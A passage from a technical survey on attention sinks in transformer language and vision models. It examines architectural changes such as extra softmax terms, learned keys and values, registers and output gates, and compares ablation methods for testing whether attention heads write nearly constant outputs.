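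Schallon takes the next stage of the experiment as evidence that the heads had been dormant and could be revived. After retraining, nearly all of them attended to other tokens, and perplexity on the training texts fell below its original value. But on a separate set of twelve prompts, the repaired model's perplexity was 28.76, worse than the original's 21.45. Resetting 18 more heads in the same column, most of them healthy, lowered the training perplexity more than resetting the collapsed heads alone. Fitting a few hundred million fresh parameters to a small body of text could produce these gains whether or not the old heads had been dormant.

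The explanation for the collapse also conflicts with the study's own figures. BLOOM encodes word order with ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the attending token, at a different rate for each head. Schallon attributes the collapse to heads with the steepest penalties. But the heads that collapse most have high index numbers, and the table of penalties shows that these heads have the weakest penalties. At a distance of 100 tokens, ALiBi lowers a token's score by 0.39 in the last head of a layer and by about 71 in the first. A head with a steep penalty can hardly attend to the start of a long text. Weak penalties may allow the other heads to form a sink there, as heads do in models without ALiBi.

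## What happens to sinks when a head has another way to write nothing?

Heads may attend to a sink because the softmax leaves them no other way to write nothing or to write a constant. If so, a model with a direct way to do either shouldn't need a sink. Several groups have trained such models. A model that no longer needs a sink may still form one, so a sink that disappears is stronger evidence for the explanation than a surviving sink is against it.

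### An extra term in the softmax

The simplest change comes from a blog post. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, argued that the standard attention formula contains a bug and proposed adding one to the softmax's denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})} .$$

The weights can now sum to less than one. The extra term acts like an invisible position whose score is always zero and whose value vector is also zero, so any weight it takes adds nothing to the output. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company released openly in 2025, replace the one with $e^{b}$, where $b$ is a learned number for each head. The total weight on real tokens is then

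$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij} = \sigma(L-b), \qquad L=\log\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}} .$$

This is the implicit gate from the discussion of switching heads, with $b$ in place of the sink's score. Miller's version sets $b$ to zero.

Suppose a head sees three tokens with value vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), and gives all three the same score.

| Score of each token | Output with ordinary softmax | Total weight with Miller's softmax | Output with Miller's softmax |
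|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2, 2) | 0.998 | (1.996, 1.996) |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 0.75 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| −5 | (2, 2) | 0.020 | (0.040, 0.040) |
| −10 | (2, 2) | 0.00014 | (0.0003, 0.0003) |

An ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering them all by the same amount changes nothing. With the extra term, their overall level matters too, so a head can shrink its output towards zero by making every score very negative.

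In a long text, a constant of one hardly matters unless the scores are low. If 1,000 tokens all score zero, they still receive 99.9 per cent of the weight. Each score would have to fall to about −11.5 to bring their total down to 1 per cent. The learned version doesn't need such low scores. With $b = 12$, the same tokens receive only 0.6 per cent when they score zero. Unlike a real sink's score, $b$ can't depend on the attending token, but this may matter little, since the sinks' scores in OLMo-7B barely varied between the attending tokens that Guo and colleagues tried.

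*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and lists changes to the softmax's denominator among the modifications that show promise against sinks. Measuring how much the learned logit contributes in the gpt-oss models would require training an otherwise identical model without it.

Clipped softmax, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows attention weights to be exactly zero. As Fesser and colleagues describe it, the method stretches each ordinary weight $a$ to $(\zeta-\gamma)a+\gamma$, with $\zeta\ge 1$ and $\gamma\le 0$, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.1$, every weight below about 0.09 becomes zero. A head can then write nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 12 or more tokens, whereas with an ordinary softmax it would write their average.

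### Learned keys and values

An invisible position with a value vector of zero can supply a no-op but not a constant. Sun and colleagues proposed a version that can supply either. They gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value vector $v'$, which every token can attend to:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j + e^{s'_i}\,v'}{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}, \qquad s'_i = \frac{q_i^\top k'}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

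The weight on the extra position depends on the attending token, but $v'$ is the same for every token and text. The extra position can therefore act as a no-op if $v'$ is close to zero, or as an explicit bias if $v'$ is longer.

One test of this idea compared three versions of GPT-2: a standard model, one trained with a sink token at the start of every text, and one with extra learned keys and values. All three performed equally well, but massive activations developed only in the first two.

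The difference between the second and third models makes sense if massive activations serve to create suitable keys and values. Every head must compute an added token's key and value from that token's vector in the residual stream, so something must make the vector stand out. With $k'$ and $v'$, each head already has its own key and value, so no token needs an unusual vector.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and extended it to a LLaMA-type model with a billion parameters. In GPT-2, learned keys and values again shrank the massive activations, but the model did worse than the standard one on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag throughout training. Comparing losses alone can miss this difference. The model's attention remained concentrated, with much of it now going to the extra position. The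 explanation predicts this, because the extra position serves the same purpose as a sink.

In the larger model, by contrast, attention went mainly to the extra position only in layers 3 to 6 and returned to the start token in later layers. The table compares learned keys and values with two other changes. Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalisation step with an S-shaped function that limits every entry separately, and variance rescaling keeps the spread of the model's weights near a target during training.

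| Change to the billion-parameter model | Largest activation | Median activation | Average accuracy on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Learned keys and values, with variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh, with variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

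Owen and colleagues conclude that learned keys and values don't work in every architecture. They define a massive activation as one that is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Although the largest activation grew slightly, the ratio in the table falls from about 1,770 to about 490, so if both figures come from the same layer, the changed model no longer meets the definition. The return of attention to the start token is stronger evidence for their conclusion. The start token may supply something that a fixed key and value can't, or the two may work equally well, so that nothing in training would favour the fixed key and value.

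Attention stayed concentrated on a few positions in all the changed models, even those whose largest activation was below 50, so a model can have sinks without massive activations. Results from OLMo-2 also suggest this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found sinks in OLMo-2, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in its seven-billion-parameter version when texts began with a start token.

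Models also differ in how much they depend on massive activations. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the activations with their averages left perplexity almost unchanged in every model that had them, so their values are close to constant.

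### Added tokens and registers

Another option is to keep the sink but give it its own position. The sink token in GPT-2 made no difference to performance, whereas the dedicated token described earlier improved a diffusion language model's HellaSwag score. This is probably because causal models like GPT-2 already have a dependable sink in the first token, so GPT-2 didn't need a fixed one.

Vision transformers have no causal masking either. In their early layers, the sink is often the class token, which summarises the whole image, while in deeper layers it tends to be an image patch. Registers take over much of this role. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in only one of the four registers, and that register also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer.

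But registers don't change what the sinks do. When Fesser and colleagues applied their diagnostics to the same model, most register sinks looked like no-ops and a smaller group looked like broadcasts, though both kinds had moved to a new position.

Moving sinks from image patches to registers can still improve a model. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with and without four registers, three times each. Average accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, 69.3 per cent with registers and 69.4 per cent without. But registers raised the average score from 0.166 to 0.187 on ADE20K, a test in which a simple classifier labels every part of an image from the model's patch vectors, and from 0.438 to 0.499 on Pascal VOC, a similar test. Both tests depend on the individual patches, so scores should improve if no patch has to serve as a sink.

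### A gate after attention

A gate lets a head write nothing without changing where it attends. In the design that Qiu and colleagues recommend, each head's output is multiplied entry by entry by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde o_i = o_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_i) .$$

Here $x_i$ is the attending token's normalised vector, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. When the sigmoid is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to or how long their value vectors are.

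They tested this on mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Several variants restrict the gate in ways that help identify what matters.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
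| Separate for every entry of every head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

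The last two rows test the explanation best. A gate that is the same for every input can close, but it can't close for one token and open for another. A gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 varies with the input but never removes more than half of the output. Both leave most of the attention on the first token, while a gate that can close for particular tokens and heads removes about 90 per cent of that attention. This fits the idea that many sinks in ordinary language models exist to switch heads off selectively.

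Gating the value vectors is an intermediate case. The gate shrinks a token's value vector by the same factor for every token that attends to it, so it can't make the head write nothing for just one of them. According to Qiu and colleagues, neither this gate nor the one shared between heads reduces attention to the first token, but in their own figures that attention fell by more than a third with each gate. They also conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. The value gate results give this some support, because the largest activation fell by 88 per cent and attention to the first token by only 36 per cent.

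Removing sinks explains only part of the improvement in quality. The gate that never goes below 0.5 achieved almost half the full gate's reduction in perplexity with the sink nearly intact. The gate shared between heads achieved about 85 per cent of that reduction while the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map, whose rank is low because value vectors have few entries.

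In another experiment, they rescaled each head's output to a standard length, apart from learned factors for its entries, before applying the output matrix. This should prevent a head from writing almost nothing by attending to a sink with a short value vector, yet perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.847. The result suggests that a model can learn to do well without heads that write almost nothing in this way. It doesn't rule out a need for no-ops in ordinary models, because a rescaled head could still write a constant, and later components could compensate for it.

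The gate also helped in ordinary models without experts. In one with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, it lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130. Qiu and colleagues then compared the models with and without the gate on RULER, a set of tasks that require using information from long texts. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the two models scored about equally at that length, 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. The researchers then changed how the models encode position so that they could read 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the ungated model's score fell to 37.9 and the gated model's to 72.9. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 31.7 and 58.8.

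Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink pattern can't adapt when the position encoding changes. This is plausible because a sink's weight depends on how far its score exceeds all the others, and changing the encoding alters those scores. The explicit gate depends only on the attending token's vector. They don't test this mechanism directly.

### Gating can also increase sinks

The gate's success in language models concerns attention to the first token, so a sink at another position could go unnoticed. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues counted sinks at every position and found that the same kind of gate increased their number. They suspected that a gate replaces only no-op sinks, because it can shrink what a head writes but gives the model no new way to send one vector to every token. They therefore also tried a separate route for shared information, called a global pathway:

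$$g = \sum_j \pi_j\, W_G\, x_j, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + u_i + \gamma_i\, W_{GO}\, g .$$

The weights $\pi_j$ come from a softmax over learned scores, and $W_G$ and $W_{GO}$ are learned matrices. $u_i$ is the ordinary attention update, and $\gamma_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1 for each token. Like a broadcast sink, the pathway adds a multiple of the same vector to every token. But that vector doesn't belong to any position, so the tokens have nothing to attend to.

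On the small artificial broadcast task, the model kept broadcasting through a sink after the pathway was added. The second layer's strongest sink still received 91 per cent of the attention. Fesser and colleagues then added a penalty on the share of attention's output that is common to all tokens. The penalty lowered the strongest sink's share to 6 per cent in both layers, with almost the same error on the task (0.144 compared with 0.140). With the penalty, swapping in $g$ from another sequence changed the output in nearly the direction expected for that sequence's message. So a model may keep using a sink even when it has an equally good alternative, which may explain the return to the start token in the billion-parameter LLaMA model.

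They then trained four large vision transformers on ImageNet. The table's first three columns give the average number of sinks per image, and the last three give scores on the image tests.

| Model | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks | All sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.602 | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 0.610 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
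| Penalised global pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate and penalised global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.606 | 0.217 | 0.610 |

With the gate alone, no-op-like sinks disappeared and broadcast-like sinks became about 40 times as common. Adding the penalised pathway removed 86 per cent of the broadcast-like sinks. Fesser and colleagues infer that sinks serve at least two functions, and that giving the model a substitute for one can change how it performs the other.

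The increase may be smaller in effect than it looks, because the count classifies a sink by the length of its value vector, which doesn't include the gate. In a gated model, a sink can produce a no-op without a short value vector, since the gate can suppress the output afterwards. Some of the 3.80 "broadcast-like" sinks may therefore write almost nothing. Measuring the sink contribution after the gate would show how many of them really broadcast.

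The evidence for the fall in no-op-like sinks is weaker than the evidence for the rise in broadcast-like ones. The main count uses the lenient rule described earlier, which lets a tenth of the tokens ignore the sink. If every token must give the sink at least half its weight, the standard model has only 0.02 no-op-like sinks per image, so the gate has almost none to remove. The increase in broadcast-like sinks holds under much stricter rules. When every token must give the sink at least 90 per cent of its weight, the count still rises from 0.00 to 1.05. Sinks are still rare in these models, since even 3.88 per image is about 1 per cent of the 368 heads counted.

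Each model was trained only once, and the two with the pathway also started with much larger scaling factors on their attention and MLP outputs, so the pathway and its penalty may not be the only cause of the drop from 3.80 to 0.53. The different scaling factors also make the scores harder to compare, although the combined model did at least as well as the standard one on all three tests. The model with the fewest sinks had the worst scores, so reducing sinks is not a sensible goal in itself.

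The results from language models fit the idea that sinks have several functions, but they also show that models can meet the same need in different ways. The experiments on replacing the sink contribution showed that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B need a constant from the first token. The gated language models gave that token little attention, so it could supply little of such a constant, yet they predicted text better than their ungated counterparts. Either they needed less of a constant, or other components, such as the MLPs, supplied it.

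## How can one test whether a head's output is nearly fixed?

An attention map can't show whether a head's output varies, because it leaves out the value vectors. Researchers ran into this problem in BERT several years before the term "attention sink" existed.

### From attention weights to weighted vectors

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT's base model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Each passage of about 128 tokens contains two [SEP] tokens, so even attention would have given the two together about 1/64.

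Clark and colleagues doubted the explanation that [SEP] collects information about a whole segment for other heads to read, because in these heads the [SEP] tokens gave over 90 per cent of their own attention to themselves and each other. They also noticed that heads with a recognisable function attend to [SEP] when that function doesn't apply, and so proposed that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The ordinary word that received the most attention from a direct object was the right verb 87 per cent of the time.

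To test this, they computed how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the response to the weights on [SEP] was very small, and they concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's output. Their measure has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i^\top v_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}.$$

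This is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short, but also if $v_j$ is long and perpendicular to $g_i$, or if the loss hardly depends on the head's output. One weight also can't change alone, because the attention weights sum to 1. Moving a small weight $\eta$ from [SEP] to token $k$ changes the loss by about $\eta\, g_i^\top (v_k - v_{\text{SEP}})$, which can be large even when the [SEP] term is zero. The result therefore suggests that [SEP] itself contributes little, but not that the head could attend elsewhere without affecting the loss.

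Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the contribution itself. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the token supplies after the output matrix:

$$\|A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = W_O\,(W_V x + b_V),$$

where $b_V$ is BERT's learned bias for value vectors. On 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had supplied, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation contributed little despite their large weights. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to get a shorter vector from it. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

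This supports the no-op reading more directly than the gradients do. However, the measure compares [SEP] with other tokens in the same passage, and a relatively small contribution could still be a constant the model depends on. The measure also ignores direction, so it counts two long contributions as large even if they cancel each other.

The bias $b_V$ complicates matters further. Because the weights sum to one, the head adds $W_O b_V$ to every output, whatever it attends to:

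$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j + W_O b_V .$$

[SEP] contributes almost nothing only if $W_V x_{\text{SEP}}$ nearly cancels $b_V$. In models with a value bias, part of any constant output comes from that bias and would be there even without a sink.

Effective attention, discussed earlier, gave another reason not to rely on the raw weights on [SEP]. Kobayashi's talk at the NLP Colloquium (2024) covered extensions of the method to residual connections and normalisation, and to feed-forward blocks (MLPs). These matter because a vector that is long compared with other heads' outputs may still be short compared with the residual stream it joins. In modern language models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that output length identified removable heads better than attention weights did, which supports Kobayashi's general point. But they measured the length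 before the output matrix and included the first position in their averages, which a test for fixed outputs should not do.

### Measuring the output

The first step is to compute what the head adds to the residual stream, after the output matrix. Suppose a head's outputs before this matrix are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which gives a deviation share of about 0.01. If the matrix shrinks the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second alone, the head writes (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the share rises to 0.5. The matrix can also lower the share, by discarding the coordinates that vary.

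The next step is to leave out the first position, which can only attend to itself, so its output shows nothing about how the head uses context. Including it distorts averages most in short texts. If every later position gives the first token 5 per cent of its weight, the average weight on that token is 14.5 per cent over a 10-token text but 5.1 per cent over 1,000 tokens. Interventions should also leave the first position unchanged, since changing it can disturb the sink that later layers depend on.

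The third step is to split the output into the sink contribution $u$ and the remainder $r$, after checking where the sinks are. Measuring only the two parts isn't enough, because they may vary together:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o-\bar o\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|u-\bar u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|r-\bar r\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,(u-\bar u)^\top (r-\bar r).$$

The last term is often negative, since any weight that leaves the sink goes to other tokens. For example, suppose the sink's value vector and the average value vector of the other tokens are both (1, 0). If the sink's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the sink contribution shrinks from (0.8, 0) to (0.2, 0) and the remainder grows from (0.2, 0) to (0.8, 0), so the output stays at (1, 0).

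One then has to compute the deviation share for $u$, $r$ and $o$, both within texts and across them. The result depends on which average is used. Adler and colleagues average a head's contribution separately for each type of attending token, so a head that writes one vector at every comma and another at every "the" would look fixed, although its output varies around a single overall average.

The fourth measurement is the share of the outputs' squared length that lies along their largest singular direction, which is the reciprocal of the stable rank. Call this share $S$ and the deviation share $D$. The largest direction captures at least as much of the outputs as the direction of their average does, so

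$$S = \max_{\|w\|=1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(w^\top o)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{\|\bar o\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2} = 1-D .$$

A small deviation share therefore guarantees a large $S$, but $S$ can be large even when the deviation share isn't small. The outputs (2, 0), (6, 0), (10, 0) and (14, 0) from the first section have an $S$ of 1 and a deviation share of 0.24. If half the outputs are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), $S$ and the deviation share are both 1.

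| $D$ | $S$ | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Necessarily large | Nearly the same vector each time |
| Large | Large | One direction, with varying strength or sign |
| Large | Small | Vectors in several different directions |

A head that tags only some tokens falls in the middle row. Readers told that its output is nearly rank-one could easily conclude that it writes a constant.

### Choosing a replacement

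To test whether the model uses the variation, one has to replace the output, and each possible replacement leaves something different in place.

| Replacement for the output | Mean squared change, as a fraction of the output's mean squared length | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Nothing |
| Average over a dataset (mean ablation) | $D$ | Whatever the outputs have in common across that dataset |
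| The head's output on another text (resample ablation) | $2D$ | The common part, plus realistic variation unrelated to the current text |
| What the head would write if it attended only to the first token | Depends on the sink's weight | The first token's value vector, including anything it carries about the current text |

The figure for resampling is $2D$ because the old and new outputs deviate independently from the average. When $D$ is above 0.5, resampling changes the output more than zeroing does, though it keeps the vectors at a realistic length. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) resamples by passing each text's activations to the next text in a batch of 25.

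Zeroing is the least suitable test for a constant, because it removes the constant along with the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) therefore applied mean ablation to the first-layer heads of a small model trained to continue number sequences. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the study concluded that the heads' outputs don't depend much on their inputs. But the result shows only that removing the variation hardly affected the model's accuracy. And because the errors are reported to one significant digit, the true error could have stayed the same or risen almost fivefold.

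Zeroing can also give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two methods when cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. Zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed a few heads in a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had linked these heads to TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. The model's scores on three mathematics competitions and a science test all fell to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing heads chosen in the same way raised the score on one of the competitions from 40 to 50. The zero scores on every test suggest that the smaller model stopped producing usable answers, rather than losing a particular skill. Losing the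 constant part of the heads' output could cause that, and a mean ablation would help to check.

Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The score fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. On simple arithmetic, it fell by 60.2 and 55.4. Mean ablation, which keeps the heads' average output, thus did about nine tenths as much damage as zero ablation, so the heads contributed mostly through the part of their output that varies.

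The average isn't always the best constant. If a head has two states, its average lies between them, at a vector that it may never write. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) addresses this problem for single neurons by using the most common activation instead of the mean. Finding the most common value is harder for a vector with many entries, but in a head with a strong sink, attending only to the first token gives a natural default. Writing $a_s$ for the sink's weight and $m$ for the average value vector of the other tokens, this replacement changes the head output, before the output matrix, by

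$$v_s - o = (1-a_s)(v_s - m).$$

Where the gate is almost closed, almost nothing changes. Where it is open, the head's response disappears.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constants that minimise the loss, starting from the average at each position. No constant can carry information about the current text, so if even the best one does badly, the model depends on the variation in the head's output. If the best constant does well where the average does badly, the average was a poor choice. However, adjusting a constant might also improve the model in unrelated ways, which would offset some of the damage from losing the variation.

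### An induction head and an entropy neuron

The choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion about a head. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 small on texts in which a sequence of 100 tokens occurs twice. Heads called induction heads help to predict the repetition. When a token appears a second time, they attend to the token that followed it the first time.

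Stolfo and colleagues studied how these heads influence "entropy neurons", units in the last layer's MLP that lower the model's confidence in its predictions. One such neuron's activation averaged about 9 during the repetition. They made two changes to the strongest induction head, in layer 5, and measured the effect on this neuron.

| What the induction head writes during the repetition | Approximate activation of the entropy neuron |
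|---|---|
| Its normal output | 9 |
| Its average output during repetitions | 8 |
| What it would write if it attended only to the first token | 4 |

Fixing the head's output at its average barely affects the neuron, so by mean ablation alone the output might as well be constant. First-token ablation, which makes the head attend only to the first token, suggests that the head strongly influences the neuron. Both results are correct because the two ablations remove different things. Stolfo and colleagues computed the average only over the second half of each text, where the repetition was under way. Mean ablation therefore removes the information about which token the head is copying, but keeps whatever the head writes during every repetition. First-token ablation removes both. It lowers the neuron's activation by five units, about four of which remain under mean ablation.

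So the part of the output that affects this neuron is nearly fixed within repeated text, but differs between repeated and ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this part as a general signal that a repetition has occurred. An average over both halves of the text would have mixed this signal with the head's ordinary output and probably given an activation between 4 and 8. Reports of mean ablation therefore need to specify which texts and positions were averaged.

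They also added the same average output during the first half of the text, before anything had repeated. This had little effect on the entropy neurons. The constant can replace the head's varying output where other components also respond to the repetition, but by itself it isn't enough to activate the neurons.

### Effects that averages and single-head tests miss

An effect can disappear from an average because it is rare or because it changes sign. As calculated earlier, a head's response at one position in a hundred can leave both the deviation share and the average loss almost unchanged. Averages are likely to hide the effects of successor heads for the same reason. These heads turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They matter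 for predicting the next number in a numbered list, for instance, but most positions in ordinary text don't continue a series.

As a safeguard, one can rank the positions by $\|o-\bar o\|$, read the texts around the highest-ranked ones, and report the change in loss at those positions separately. It is better still to collect texts where the head's suspected function applies, as Gould and colleagues did with days, months, numbers and letters, because random samples may contain too few examples.

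Stolfo and colleagues examined another entropy neuron whose activation the layer-5 induction head raised on the first few tokens of a repetition and lowered on the rest. Averaging the signed change over all positions would partly cancel the two effects, so it helps to average the size of the change as well.

Tests of single heads have a different weakness, which is that they can miss small effects that add up. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how Michel and colleagues (2019) removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. But suppose that replacing any one of 1,024 heads with its average output raises the loss by 0.002, which increases perplexity by only 0.2 per cent. If the effects simply added, replacing all the heads would raise the loss by about 2 and multiply perplexity by nearly eight. The actual total could be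 larger or smaller, so researchers need to replace heads in increasingly large groups.

The same applies to the deviation share. A layer might have 32 heads, each with a mean squared output length of 1 and a deviation share of 0.01. Suppose their average outputs are all perpendicular, but their deviations are equal on every input. The squared length of the summed averages is about 31.7, and the mean squared length of the summed deviations is $(32 \times 0.1)^2 \approx 10.2$. The layer's deviation share is then about 0.24, compared with 0.01 for each head. If the deviations were uncorrelated, the layer's share would also be 0.01. Measuring each layer's summed output distinguishes these cases, while measuring the heads separately can't.

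### Reactions in later layers

Replacing one head's output changes the input to every later layer. Later heads may then attend to different tokens, and their new outputs can offset the damage or make it worse. If they offset it, the loss barely changes even if the original output varied and the model was using it.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to limit such reactions. The method runs the model once normally to record every attention weight, then again with the chosen heads zeroed and the recorded weights in place. This keeps later attention patterns fixed while still letting later value vectors change. In that study, the results were similar to those from ordinary zeroing. A large difference between the two methods' results would suggest that later heads were redirecting their attention in response to the zeroing.

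Measuring only a head's direct contribution to a later component doesn't avoid the problem. For most of the entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution tended to lower the activation, yet making the strongest head attend only to the first token lowered it too. Stolfo and colleagues infer that components in between turn the negative contribution into a positive one. The direct effect and the total effect are different measurements, so it helps to report both.

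Normalisation is another indirect route by which even a perfectly constant vector has effects that vary with the input. Suppose a head adds a constant vector of length 4, perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream. At a token where the rest has length 3, the total has length 5. The next normalisation step divides by the total length, so the rest shrinks to 60 per cent of the size it would have had without the constant. At a token where the rest has length 12, the same constant shrinks it only to about 95 per cent.

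Entropy neurons work in a similar way. They write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. But their output makes the vector longer, which increases the divisor in the final normalisation step. This shrinks the rest of the vector and brings the scores closer together. If one token's score exceeds another's by 2, the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability. Shrinking the gap to 1.2 reduces that ratio to about 3.3, without changing which token ranks first.

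To measure this route, Stolfo and colleagues twice replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it at its original value. In GPT-2 small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss depended on the change in the divisor. In the Pythia and Gemma models, the share was 30 to 40 per cent.

The same control could help to interpret the effect of deleting a sink's constant contribution. If keeping the divisors at their original values removes most of the damage, the constant vector mattered mainly for its length. For a head in an early layer, the control requires recording and holding the divisor at every later normalisation step, not just the last one.
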